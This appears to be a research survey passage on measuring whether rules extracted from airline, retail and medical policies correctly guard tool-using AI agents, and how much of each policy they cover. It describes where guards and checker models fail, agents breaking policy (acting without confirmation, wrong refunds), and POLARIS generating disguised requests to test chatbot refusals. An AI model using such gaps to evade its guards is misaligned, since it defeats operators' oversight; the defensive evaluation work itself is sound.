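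## Measuring whether the extracted rules are correct

Several rules that NOMOS compiled passed its checks without matching their clauses, because the checks test only whether a rule can work. Researchers have tried to measure whether a rule is faithful to its clause by matching rules to source passages, comparing individual fields, testing for equivalence with a gold policy, running unit tests, translating rules back into English, or observing what a guarded agent does. NOMOS's rule for basic economy tickets is useful for testing these measures because Yu and colleagues worked out which calls it gets wrong.

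### Which calls the basic economy rule gets wrong

NOMOS turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that also blocks cabin upgrades. But the airline policy that Barres and colleagues published with τ²-bench lets customers change cabin on any reservation, including basic economy, if they keep the same flights.

Suppose that the customer has confirmed the change, hasn't flown any part of the trip and is paying by a valid method. The policy and the rule then give these answers:

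| Cabin on record | Requested change | Policy | NOMOS rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic economy | Different flights | Forbids | Blocks |
| Basic economy | Higher cabin, same flights | Permits | Blocks |
| Economy | Different flights on the same route | Permits | Allows |
| Economy | Different cabin, same flights | Permits | Allows |

Yu and colleagues replayed the rules over recorded conversations in which an unguarded agent had passed its task. This rule would have refused 15 calls, and all 15 were attempts to change only the cabin. At least four of these refusals were wrong. The other 11 calls may have broken some other requirement, such as how the agent should present the price difference, but none of them broke the clause that the rule enforces. (An agent that changes a basic economy customer's flights usually fails the task, so this sample would contain few correct refusals.)

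### Measures that compare text

Passage matching, which Zwerdling and colleagues used to score ToolGuard's first stage, would not detect an error in this rule, because the rule quotes the right sentence and guards the right tool. A reviewer who listed every sentence relevant to the tool might notice that no rule cites the permission to change cabin, but the gap would look harmless because permissions often need no rule of their own.

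Field similarity, the measure behind P2T's low scores, would also score the faulty rule too high. The rule has the same type, tool and source clause as a correct rule, but its predicate lacks the condition that the flights are changing. With full marks for the three matching fields and half marks for the predicate, it would score 0.875. The measure can also score a correct rule too low, because two rules can mean the same thing in different words.

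Back-translation might also miss the error. A model that saw only the rule could reasonably describe it as "blocks flight updates on basic economy reservations", which sounds like the clause. Whoever compares the two can spot the difference only if they know that the tool also changes cabins and that another clause permits cabin changes.

### Measures that compare decisions

Equivalence to a gold policy is the strictest of these measures because the two policies must agree on every possible request. Vatsa and colleagues used it to score AutoCedar. A solver would find the upgrade in the table's second row if the gold policy permits it.

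The hand-written reference rules for NOMOS can't be used to detect the compiler's mistake because they repeat it, attaching the same predicate to the same tool. On the unguarded airline conversations, the reference rules refused all 228 calls that the compiled rules refused. The compiled rules' precision therefore appears perfect, even though those 228 calls include every upgrade that the compiled rule wrongly blocked.

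The shared mistake also affects the violation rates slightly. The reference rules flagged 234 violations in the unguarded airline runs, and 10 of these were cabin changes that broke no other encoded clause. Without them, the rate would be 63.5% instead of 66.3%.

Unit tests detect the error only if someone thinks of the right case. A person who read only the basic economy sentence would probably test a flight change on a basic economy ticket and another on an economy ticket, and the rule would pass both. To write the upgrade test, they would need to have read the cabin clause. Tests that a model writes from its own list of requirements have the same problem.

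The guarded agent's behaviour is even weaker evidence of whether the rules are correct. With this rule in force, the agent's success on airline tasks rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. Fourteen of the 15 refusals came from a single task, and failing one of the 50 tasks every time would lower the average by at most two points. Some of the original answer keys are also wrong, as Princeton reports. ShieldAgent's rule recall has a related weakness because it uses the extracted rules to define violations.

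NOMOS's own replay check didn't flag the rule either. The check flags a binding only when the refusal rate reaches 90%, and the rules guarding this tool together refused 31 of its 43 calls in successful conversations, or 72%.

Yu and colleagues found the error by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 review the 109 calls that the airline and retail rules would have refused in successful runs. For each call, the model received the full policy and the preceding conversation. It classified 57 of the calls as permitted. Of these, 48 depended on how much a customer's confirmation covers, six were retail calls where the records showed that the model was wrong, and three were the basic economy upgrades. In a fourth upgrade case, the model misread the clause just as the compiler had and endorsed the wrongful refusal. With only one example, the review could easily have missed the problem.

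### What AgentSpec's precision and recall measure

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides the best-known accuracy figures for rules written by a model. It introduces a language for rules that software checks while an agent runs. Each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to test, and a response such as stopping the agent or asking the user. For embodied agents, which control robots, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% for rules written by OpenAI's o1.

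Wang and colleagues summarised ten safety guidelines, such as "Do not place objects that cannot be heated on a stove burner", from SafeAgentBench, the dataset they used for testing. They gave o1 a description of the agent and its tools, three sample rules, and 25 of the dataset's 250 dangerous scenarios as examples. Because o1 didn't extract its rules from a policy document, the hardest parts of extraction, such as finding the relevant clauses and combining them with their exceptions, were already done or didn't arise.

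The labels on the two figures are probably the wrong way round. The paper also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is normally called recall. With 25 scenarios used as examples, 225 remained for testing, and

215 / 225 = 95.56%

If 215 is the number of correct blocks, the other figure fits precision:

215 / 303 = 70.96%

On this reading, the rules caught nearly every dangerous task, but 88 of the 303 tasks they blocked were safe. One of the paper's examples fits this reading: o1 turned a guideline against pouring liquids "to prevent unsafe results" into a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the 70.96% to dangerous cases that the rules missed.

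Their driving experiment is closer to extraction from regulations. They asked o1, without giving it examples, for rules to prevent violations of six traffic requirements. The rules prevented five of eight violations. Two of the failures involved traffic lights. In the third, the rule limited the car's speed in fog or rain only when the car was in the fast lane.

Even some of the successful rules were crude. Two rules for preventing collisions both get a perfect score when only violations are counted, but o1's rule made the car stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres, while the hand-written rule adjusted following, yielding and overtaking distances.

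### Auditing the violation checker

The 66.3% violation rate for unguarded airline agents depends on the reference rules, so Yu and colleagues also audited those rules. They took 160 state-changing calls from guarded and unguarded runs, 80 from each domain. Under the reference rules, 60 of these calls were violations and 100 were clean. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged every call twice, once with the full policy and once with only the clauses that the reference rules encode, without seeing the rules or their classifications.

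The judge agreed with the rules on 50.0% of calls when it had the full policy and 51.6% when it had only the encoded clauses. Corrected for chance, agreement was −0.01 and 0.02, where 0 means chance-level agreement. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that the checker was worthless.

Yu and colleagues then examined the 77 disagreements on the encoded clauses. If a disagreement depended on a fact, such as when the customer booked, they looked it up in the recorded tool results.

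| Cause of disagreement | Calls |
|---|---|
| The judge got a fact wrong | 30 |
| The judge and the rules interpreted a clause differently | 43 |
| The rules missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

Some of the judge's mistakes were elementary. In four cases, it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier was too old for the 24-hour cancellation window. In seven others, it objected to a cabin change because the agent hadn't checked whether the customer had already flown part of the trip, even though every flight was still in the future.

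The reference rules missed three violations, all in retail. In one, the agent sent a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card. In the other two, it exchanged an item for an identical one. Yu and colleagues added two rules to catch these violations and recalculated the retail rates. The unguarded rate rose from 27.7% to 30.8%. The guarded rate more than doubled, from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the compiled rules also lacked both rules.

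A checker can be fairly accurate despite a low agreement score, and a few real misses can still change a result substantially. The audit works by resolving disagreements, so it can't expose mistakes that both sides made. It didn't report the basic economy error. The sample probably included only about one of the 10 affected calls, and the judge may not have had the cabin clause when it worked from the encoded clauses alone.

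### How much one "yes" covers

Of the 43 differences in interpretation, 24 were about how many actions one confirmation covers. Before any action that updates the database, the agent must "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed".

The reference rules require a new yes for each action, while the judge accepted one yes for everything the agent had announced.

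The wording somewhat supports the stricter reading, because it refers to "any action" and "the action details". Asking before each call also prevents an agent from applying an old approval to something new. But a customer who has just approved two clearly described changes may wonder why the agent is asking again, and the sentence doesn't rule out listing several actions and getting one yes for all of them. In retail, at least, the agent can't avoid the ambiguity by combining the calls, because the policy limits it to one tool call at a time.

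The unguarded airline agent's violation rate depends heavily on which reading is used. For the same calls, the rate is 66.3% (234 calls) under the stricter reading and 36.8% (about 130 calls) under the judge's.

The other 19 differences concerned the first half of the requirement. The reference rules check for a yes but not whether the agent listed the details first, because Yu and colleagues had no mechanical way to test that. An agent could ask "Shall I go ahead?" without saying what it was about to do, and a yes would still satisfy the rules.

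### Clauses with no single correct rule

Disputes like the one over confirmation arise elsewhere too. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, identified 15 places in the airline policy and two in the retail policy where a competent agent could defend more than one action. One of the retail clauses lets the agent use the exchange and modification tools "once per order" without specifying whether a failed attempt counts.

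In another case, the policy allows basic economy customers to upgrade to economy and economy customers to change flights, but it doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade in order to change flights. Some agents offer this workaround and others refuse it, and Cao considers both defensible.

The obvious way to repair the NOMOS rule is to block a call if the cabin is basic economy and the flights are changing. A customer who has upgraded from basic economy could then change flights if the rule checks the current cabin, but not if it checks the cabin originally booked. Both versions allow an upgrade without a flight change, which the original rule wrongly blocked, so both would pass a test for that error.

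According to Cao, τ³-bench now permits the workaround in one task and prohibits it in another. The maintainers changed the tasks' instructions but not the policy. Even a carefully written rule taken from the policy can't match both answers.

Cao also tested three models on the airline tasks. GPT-5 passed 32.1% of its attempts at the seven tasks affected by these ambiguities and 64.5% of its attempts at the others. For Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3, the gap was only about five points. Seven tasks are too few to show precisely how much ambiguity lowers pass rates, and deciding which readings are defensible takes judgement. Still, the opposite answers in τ³-bench are good evidence that this clause is unclear.

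Until somebody with authority over the policy decides such a question, an accuracy score for the rule measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. Cao separates these cases from real mistakes in the key, where the expected action is wrong on any reading of the policy. The key is mistaken about the basic economy upgrade, because the policy explicitly permits it. Somebody still has to decide whether the policy allows an upgrade followed by a flight change, and adding one sentence to the policy would settle this for every task.

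### Mutual entailment

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes an exact definition of a correct translation, which it calls mutual entailment. The document and the rules must reach the same decision in every situation that the deployed agent could encounter. For every such state s and action a,

the document permits a in s ↔ the rules permit a in s

The guard will miss violations if the rules permit something the document forbids, and it will over-block if they forbid something the document permits. The NOMOS rule fails only by over-blocking.

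Nobody can check this condition directly, because the left side is prose and prose is ambiguous. Any automatic comparison therefore has some chance of being wrong. The paper divides the problem into three open questions:

- Grounding: which predicates do the rules need, and what exactly do they mean? A document may refer to "sensitive" data or "trusted" sites without defining either. For the basic economy clause, the rules need a way to tell a flight change from a cabin change.
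- Checkability: would restricting how people write policies, or which kinds of rules they allow, make the comparison reliable enough to trust?
- Synthesis: can a translator come with a limit on how far its rules may depart from the document, and can it update the rules as the agent's task develops?

### Comparing two formal versions

A solver can compare two formal versions of a document, though it can't interpret the original text. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to build tests of whether agents follow procedural manuals. GPT 5.4 takes part of a manual and generates a scenario, such as an employee requesting a monitor that is in stock. It then separately writes a set of checks on the agent's tool calls and a world model, which describes when each tool may run and what it changes. In this scenario, one check is that the agent never creates a purchase order for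 the monitor.

The solver Z3 searches for sequences of up to 16 calls on which the two versions disagree. It does this in two directions:

1. It looks for a sequence that passes every check but uses a tool when the world model doesn't allow it. Either the checks are too weak or the world model is too strict.
2. It takes each check in turn and looks for a sequence that the world model allows and that fails only this check. Either the check is too strict or the world model is too loose.

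A language model examines each conflict and proposes a repair to one of the two versions. After at most five rounds, people can review any remaining conflicts.

This process would catch the basic economy error if only one version contained it. Suppose a check forbade the update tool for a customer who wanted an upgrade, but the world model allowed cabin changes. The second search would find a sequence in which the agent upgrades the customer and only that check fails.

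If both versions contained the error, no such sequence would exist and the solver would report no conflict. This could easily happen, because the same model writes both versions from the same part of the manual. If that part left out the cabin clause, neither version would include the exception.

The benefit of a second reading depends on how often it repeats the first one's mistakes:

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

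If each reading misinterprets 10% of clauses and the mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of clauses. If the second reading also misinterprets half of the clauses that the first got wrong, both will be wrong on 5%. On some of these clauses, both readings will make the same mistake, which the solver can't detect.

GPT 5.4 generated 703 test cases for MANTRA across six domains, and the comparison rejected all but the 297 that passed both searches. Anand and colleagues inspected the cases that passed, removed 12 for practical problems such as requiring an exact string, and found none in which the model had invented the same thing in both versions.

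Finding none among 297 would normally put the true rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That assumes the checkers would recognise a mistake they shared with the compiler. The people who wrote NOMOS's reference rules had the airline policy in front of them and still made the same mistake as the compiler.

Using a different model for the second reading may help. When Yu and colleagues compiled the airline policy with two models, both misapplied the same insurance clause, but gemma attached it to the tool for changing flights and the frontier model attached it to the tool for changing baggage. Comparing the two outputs would have exposed both errors. Two runs of gemma would probably have agreed, since the same mistake appeared in five of its candidates.

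### Auditing a rule set

Someone who has to approve a set of extracted rules could proceed as follows:

1. For each tool that changes data, collect every passage that bears on it, including permissions and exceptions. List everything the tool can do, since one tool may perform both a forbidden action and a permitted one.
2. Write test calls from these passages before looking at the rules. Include at least one call for each permission, and pairs of calls that differ in a single fact, such as whether the flights change.
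3. Run the tests, then replay the rules over recorded conversations. Read every refusal in the conversations that ended well, with the full policy at hand, and a sample of the calls that the rules allowed.
4. When two reviewers disagree, check the records first. If they agree on the facts but still disagree about the clause, ask the policy's owner to decide, and add the decision to the policy.
5. Check some of the cases on which everybody agreed, preferably with a reviewer who hasn't seen the rules or the earlier verdicts.
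6. Report missed violations and wrongful blocks separately for each clause. If a clause is still awaiting a decision, give the figures under each reading.
7. Repeat the tests whenever the policy, a tool or the code behind a predicate changes.

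## Measuring how much of the policy is covered

An audit of the rules can miss a clause that has no rule, because nothing happens when an agent breaks it. Coverage figures should reveal such gaps, but researchers use the word for at least four different quantities:

- the share of clauses for which a pipeline wrote at least one rule
- the share of requirements that software could enforce at all
- the share of enforceable requirements that the rules encode
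- the share of requirements that at least one test exercises

Suppose a policy has 100 clauses, each with two requirements. A guard could enforce both requirements in 60 of the clauses and neither in the other 40, which concern matters such as tone. Pipeline A writes rules for 90 clauses, including 54 of the enforceable ones, but each rule captures only one of the two requirements. It also generates a test for every rule. Pipeline B writes rules for 55 clauses, all of them enforceable, and captures both requirements in each. Its developers have tested 30 of those requirements.

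| Measure | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses with at least one rule | 90 of 100 (90%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| Requirements that a guard could enforce | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Enforceable requirements with a rule | 54 of 120 (45%) | 110 of 120 (92%) |
| Enforceable requirements with a test | 54 of 120 (45%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |

A's developers could advertise 90% coverage, even though B's rules enforce twice as many requirements. B's coverage would fall from 92% to 55% if its developers divided by all 200 requirements. None of these measures shows whether the rules are faithful, so NOMOS's basic economy rule would count as covering its clause even though it is unfaithful.

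### How much software could enforce

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what a guard could enforce. The researchers reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety, of which 49 gave the agent no policy and only five had general rules specific enough to verify. They analysed two of the five, τ²-Bench and CAR-bench, and created a policy for MedAgentBench, in which an agent works with electronic medical records.

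They first excluded statements that only give information, that the agent's behaviour cannot fulfil, or that assume tools the medical agent doesn't have. For each remaining requirement, they judged whether ordinary program code could enforce it, for example by checking a call's arguments, asking the user for confirmation in a fixed way, or replacing the agent's message with a template.

| Policy | Statements | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by code |
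|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks were enough for 95% of the enforceable requirements. The other five, all medical, needed a record of the order of events or of where information came from.

The 74% is far higher than P2T's result for legal documents, where only 45 of 385 rules could be checked from inputs and outputs. One reason is that Hong and colleagues chose policies that were already verifiable and concerned agents with a known set of tools, so their figure doesn't apply to company handbooks in general.

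Code could not enforce four kinds of requirements: how the agent should talk, not inventing information, following a set order of steps in a conversation, and anything that needs common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't reliably recognise every way of asking.

Hong and colleagues suggest that a developer could replace this clause with a stricter test, such as blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The clause would then have a rule, but the tools would stay blocked for a customer who wrote "I'd like compensation for the delay". A coverage figure that counted this clause as encoded would not show that its meaning had changed.

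### Why only 23 of the 88 medical rules became code

Language models wrote the medical policy in two parts. GPT-5.2 produced 50 requirements from a description of the assistant and its tools. The rest came from an automated hazard analysis, which used GPT-5 to work through how the system could cause harm and produced 5,138 candidate requirements. The researchers took a random 4% of the candidates, used a language model to consolidate them into 77, and sampled 20. Splitting these 20 into single requirements and removing duplicates left 38.

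The total of 88 therefore depends on how many candidates the researchers sampled. A guard that enforced all 88 requirements would still leave out most of what the hazard analysis found, although many of the 5,138 candidates were presumably similar.

The published counts give this breakdown of the policy:

| Outcome | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Out of scope | 31 |
| In scope, but probably not enforceable by code | 23 |
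| Already enforced by the benchmark | 1 |
| Enforceable, but needing medical expertise | 10 |
| Coded by hand | 23 |
| **Total** | **88** |

One of the ten that needed expertise concerns the right dosage units for different medicines. A program could easily check a unit against an approved list, but someone with medical knowledge has to write the list, and the researchers had no such expert.

The same 23 guards cover 26% of the whole policy, 40% of the requirements in scope, and 68% of the requirements that code could enforce. All three percentages are correct, so a report that gives only one needs to state its denominator.

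When GPT-5 performed ordinary medical tasks without the guards, 23% of runs broke at least one of the 23 coded rules. With the guards on, the rate was necessarily zero because the same guards counted the violations. Neither rate includes violations of the other 65 rules. The agent's success rate rose from 59% to 67% with the guards on, so at least these 23 guards did not keep it from completing tasks.

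CAR-bench's own measure of policy compliance, which relies partly on a language model as judge and isn't limited to the coded rules, rose from 0.83 to 0.97 with guards for all 17 enforceable requirements. This is better evidence that the guards cover most of what matters in that policy.

### Replaying the medical runs

Mondl and colleagues gave the same medical policy to their Cedar pipeline and replayed recorded runs against the resulting rules. They measured what they call enforcement coverage. A run counted as blocked if the rules would have refused at least one call in it. They did not measure whether an agent could still do its job under the rules.

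| Runs on ordinary tasks | Runs with a violation, by Hong and colleagues' 23 rules | Runs blocked by the Cedar rules | Blocked, among runs that attempted a write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic web-request tools, no guards | 39.0% | 30.3% | 89 of 89 |
| Specific medical tools, no guards | 23.0% | 57.7% | 79 of 84 |
| Medical tools with the 23 guards | 0.0% | 55.7% | 85 of 86 |

Mondl and colleagues attribute the high block rates to wider coverage of the policy. They describe the Cedar rate as consistently higher than the violation rate, but it is lower in the first row, so at least 26 runs that Hong and colleagues counted as violations passed the Cedar rules. The Cedar rate was also lower on adversarial tasks with the generic tools, at 72% compared with a violation rate of 78%.

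A block rate doesn't measure policy coverage. A single rule that refused every write would block 100% of the runs that attempted a write, but it would encode at most one clause of the policy.

The published rule files contain 39 rules that forbid something. Of these, 20 come from the code of Hong and colleagues' tools, and the other 19 cite the policy and encode 17 of its numbered clauses. Mondl and colleagues count 56 clauses in the policy file, so they encoded about 30% of them. Hong and colleagues coded 26% of the requirements by hand. One numbered clause can contain several requirements, so these figures don't show which set of rules covers more of the policy.

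### Wider coverage or over-blocking?

The two rules that refused the most calls, 416 each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity before a write and to get the user's confirmation. The totals match because both rules read the same true-or-false value, `pending_write_confirmed`, which makes them effectively one check. The value is true only if the assistant has restated the patient's record number and date of birth and the user has confirmed in the latest turn. The two rules are also the only published ones that name a generic tool for sending writes, so the result of 89 out of 89 probably depends mainly on them.

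The agent in the benchmark can ask a user to confirm a write. If nobody could confirm writes, a 100% block rate would be meaningless. Hong and colleagues had a language model play the user and gave it the patient details needed for authorisation. According to comments in the Cedar files, their guarded tools include one that asks the user to reply "CONFIRM".

Missing data doesn't explain the result either. The confirmation rule also fires when the conversation record is absent, but the restatement rule does not. The two rules' totals are equal, so the record was present each time.

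This leaves two main explanations. Agents may often have attempted a write without asking first, as they did in the airline tests, or the software that sets `pending_write_confirmed` may have missed real confirmations, for example because the patient's details appeared in the confirmation tool's output instead of the assistant's message. The published totals don't distinguish between them. Even in the guarded runs, an agent might have attempted a write too early, received an error, asked the user and then succeeded, and the replay would still count that run as blocked.

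Other rules over-block by design, and some of the comments in the files acknowledge this:

- The policy tells the agent to ask whether a duplicate entry is intended. The Cedar rule refuses all duplicates, because the recorded runs contain no sign of that kind of confirmation.
- The policy allows a failed write to be retried if the agent can establish that the first attempt had no effect. The rule refuses every such retry.
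- One rule, copied from the tools' code, refuses any service request whose priority is not "stat", meaning immediate. Another refuses "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. An ordinary request can satisfy both only by leaving the priority out. The first of these rules fired 280 times.
- After a tool error, a rule refuses every further call. If only a successful call clears the error, the agent could never use a tool again. This would be the same kind of deadlock that NOMOS found in its authentication rule.

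The Cedar rules also refused calls in many runs that never attempted a write. With the medical tools and no guards, they blocked 94 of 216 such runs, although the paper describes runs without a write as impossible to block. The rule about tool errors and a limit of 50 records per query could both cause these refusals. Mondl and colleagues chose the limit of 50 themselves, since the policy only tells the agent to retrieve what it needs.

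Under Hong and colleagues' guards, the agent completed 67% of 300 tasks, or about 200. The Cedar rules would have refused no calls in 133 of the 300 runs. If these are the same runs, as the comparison implies, the rules would have refused at least one call in 67 or more successful runs. Some of those runs may have violated policy clauses that nobody had coded by hand, since the benchmark doesn't check the policy when it scores a task. But the study provides no evidence that an agent could complete these tasks under the Cedar rules. Running an agent with the rules enforced would show how many of the refusals it could recover from.

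### The gaps behind NOMOS's remaining violations

Yu and colleagues traced the violations that remained under NOMOS to particular clauses and tools. This reveals more than a block rate does, because each gap has a specific repair. The 40 violations in retail had these causes:

| Requirement | Violations | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Send refunds to the original payment method or a gift card; don't exchange an item for itself | 21 | No compiled rule for either clause |
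| Get confirmation before a change | 14 | Mostly a tool that the rule didn't guard |
| Look up the order first | 5 | No compiled rule |

The confirmation clause had a rule, but the compiler never attached it to `modify_user_address`, the tool that changes a customer's stored address. Nine of the 14 violations were calls to that tool. In four others, the customer gave only one approval, and the agent changed the stored address and then the address on a pending order. Because NOMOS wasn't guarding the first change, it didn't treat the approval as used up. The last violation is unexplained, since the rules block the call on replay but the live guard allowed it.

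Confirmation would therefore appear covered if coverage were counted by clause, whereas counting each pair of a clause and a tool would have exposed the gap before any agent ran.

In the airline tests, all three remaining violations concerned baggage charges. When Llama-3.3-70B was the agent, there were two, and both were failures to look up the reservation first. Tracing violations finds only the gaps that a particular agent reaches, so a rarely used tool could remain unguarded for a long time.

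It also can't detect a clause that is missing from both the guard and the rules used to count violations. The compiler proposed rules from only six of the eight sections in the airline policy and eight of the 12 in the retail policy. In the audit of the reference rules, the judge with the full policies flagged 14 calls that those rules had accepted, citing clauses that the rules don't encode. One flag concerned a change to a trip's origin or destination, and another concerned a price the agent hadn't recalculated. Some of the 14 calls may have been compliant, but the violation rate would be the same either way.

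### Generating tests from the policy

Tests derived from the policy itself can provide another way to assess coverage. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes POLARIS, a system that turns policies into requests a chatbot should refuse. Its sources are the usage policies of nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents.

A language model first splits each policy into single prohibitions. "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" becomes two. The model then writes each one in first-order logic, which can make statements about all objects of a kind. For a ban on compromising other people's privacy, the formula is

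∀p ∀x ∀y (User(x) ∧ Person(y) ∧ Privacy(p, y)) → F(Compromise(x, p))

where ∀ means "for all" and F means "forbidden". If x is a user and p is the privacy of some person y, then x must not compromise p.

POLARIS next builds a graph from all the formulas, with people and things as points and actions as the links between them. The system merges points with similar meanings, such as "client" and "user", and a language model adds plausible links that the policies don't mention. For example, it can link privacy to medical records, and medical records to unauthorised access.

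A random walk through the graph then produces an outline of a violation. Each walk has eight steps, two to four of which are actions, and can combine prohibitions from different policies. Another model turns the outline into a realistic request, often with an innocent-sounding reason. POLARIS generated 28,660 requests this way for $70.52.

Lu and colleagues define policy clause coverage as the share of rules for which the system produced at least one violating request. POLARIS reached 100% on all 13 sources. Among existing test sets, MaliciousInstruct covered 46% of the rules in OpenAI's policy, but AirBench 2024 covered every rule in nine of the 13 sources and at least 87.5% in each of the other four.

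A score of 100% is less impressive for a system that generates its tests from the rules it is scored on, because it needs only one request per rule. The percentages for the other test sets imply that the researchers divided OpenAI's policy into 13 rules and Anthropic's into 82, so a single request probably tests a much smaller part of an OpenAI rule than of an Anthropic rule.

The 100% may also depend on which prohibitions are included in the denominator. A language model judged 92% of the logical translations to be correct, and POLARIS discards formulas that fail its automatic checks. The paper doesn't explain whether a prohibition still counts after POLARIS discards its formula. If such prohibitions are excluded, the 100% applies only to rules whose formulas passed the checks.

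The paper also reports a "coverage score", the percentage of requests in another test set that are similar to a request in POLARIS's output. For SOS-Bench, a set of questions about hazardous science, the score is 8.9% with a strict definition of similarity and 94.9% with a loose one. The score compares two test sets, so it doesn't measure coverage of a policy.

POLARIS sends single messages to a chatbot, and Lu and colleagues leave agents and longer conversations to future work. POLARIS also generates only violations, so a builder would need another source of permitted requests to test whether a guard blocks too much.

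### What a coverage report should list

Some systems already keep part of the necessary record. ToolGuard gives a reason for each requirement it sets aside, and NOMOS logs every rule it rejects or repairs. But if the model never proposed a rule for a clause, that clause won't appear in a log of rejected rules, so the report has to start from the policy document.

The comments in the Cedar files come close to this. For three of the sections the files cover, the comments list ten clauses that have no rule, usually because code can't judge what the agent writes. They also name four whole sections that the files omit for the same reason. But clause 2.3 is missing from both the encoded clauses and the omitted ones. Since the numbering runs from 2.1 to 2.5, a check for missing numbers would have found it.

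A useful report would have a row for every clause, with its rule or the reason it has none, and would name whoever enforces the rest. For some of the clauses discussed above, it might look like this:

| Clause | Rule | Gap | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: confirm before any change | Confirmation rule | Doesn't guard `modify_user_address` | A developer adds the tool |
| Retail: refund to the original payment method or a gift card | None | The compiler missed it | Staff approve refunds until a developer writes the rule |
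| Medical: use the right dosage units | None | Needs a list for each medicine | A pharmacist supplies the list |
| Airline: don't volunteer compensation | None | Needs judgement about what the customer asked for | A second model reads the conversation before any payment |
| Airline: no subjective recommendations | None | Involves no tool call | A supervisor reviews a sample of replies |

Each rule's entry should also list the tools it guards and how many permitted and forbidden calls its tests include. If a rule is stricter or weaker than its clause, as with the exact word "compensation", the entry should describe the difference so that the policy's owner can decide whether to accept it.
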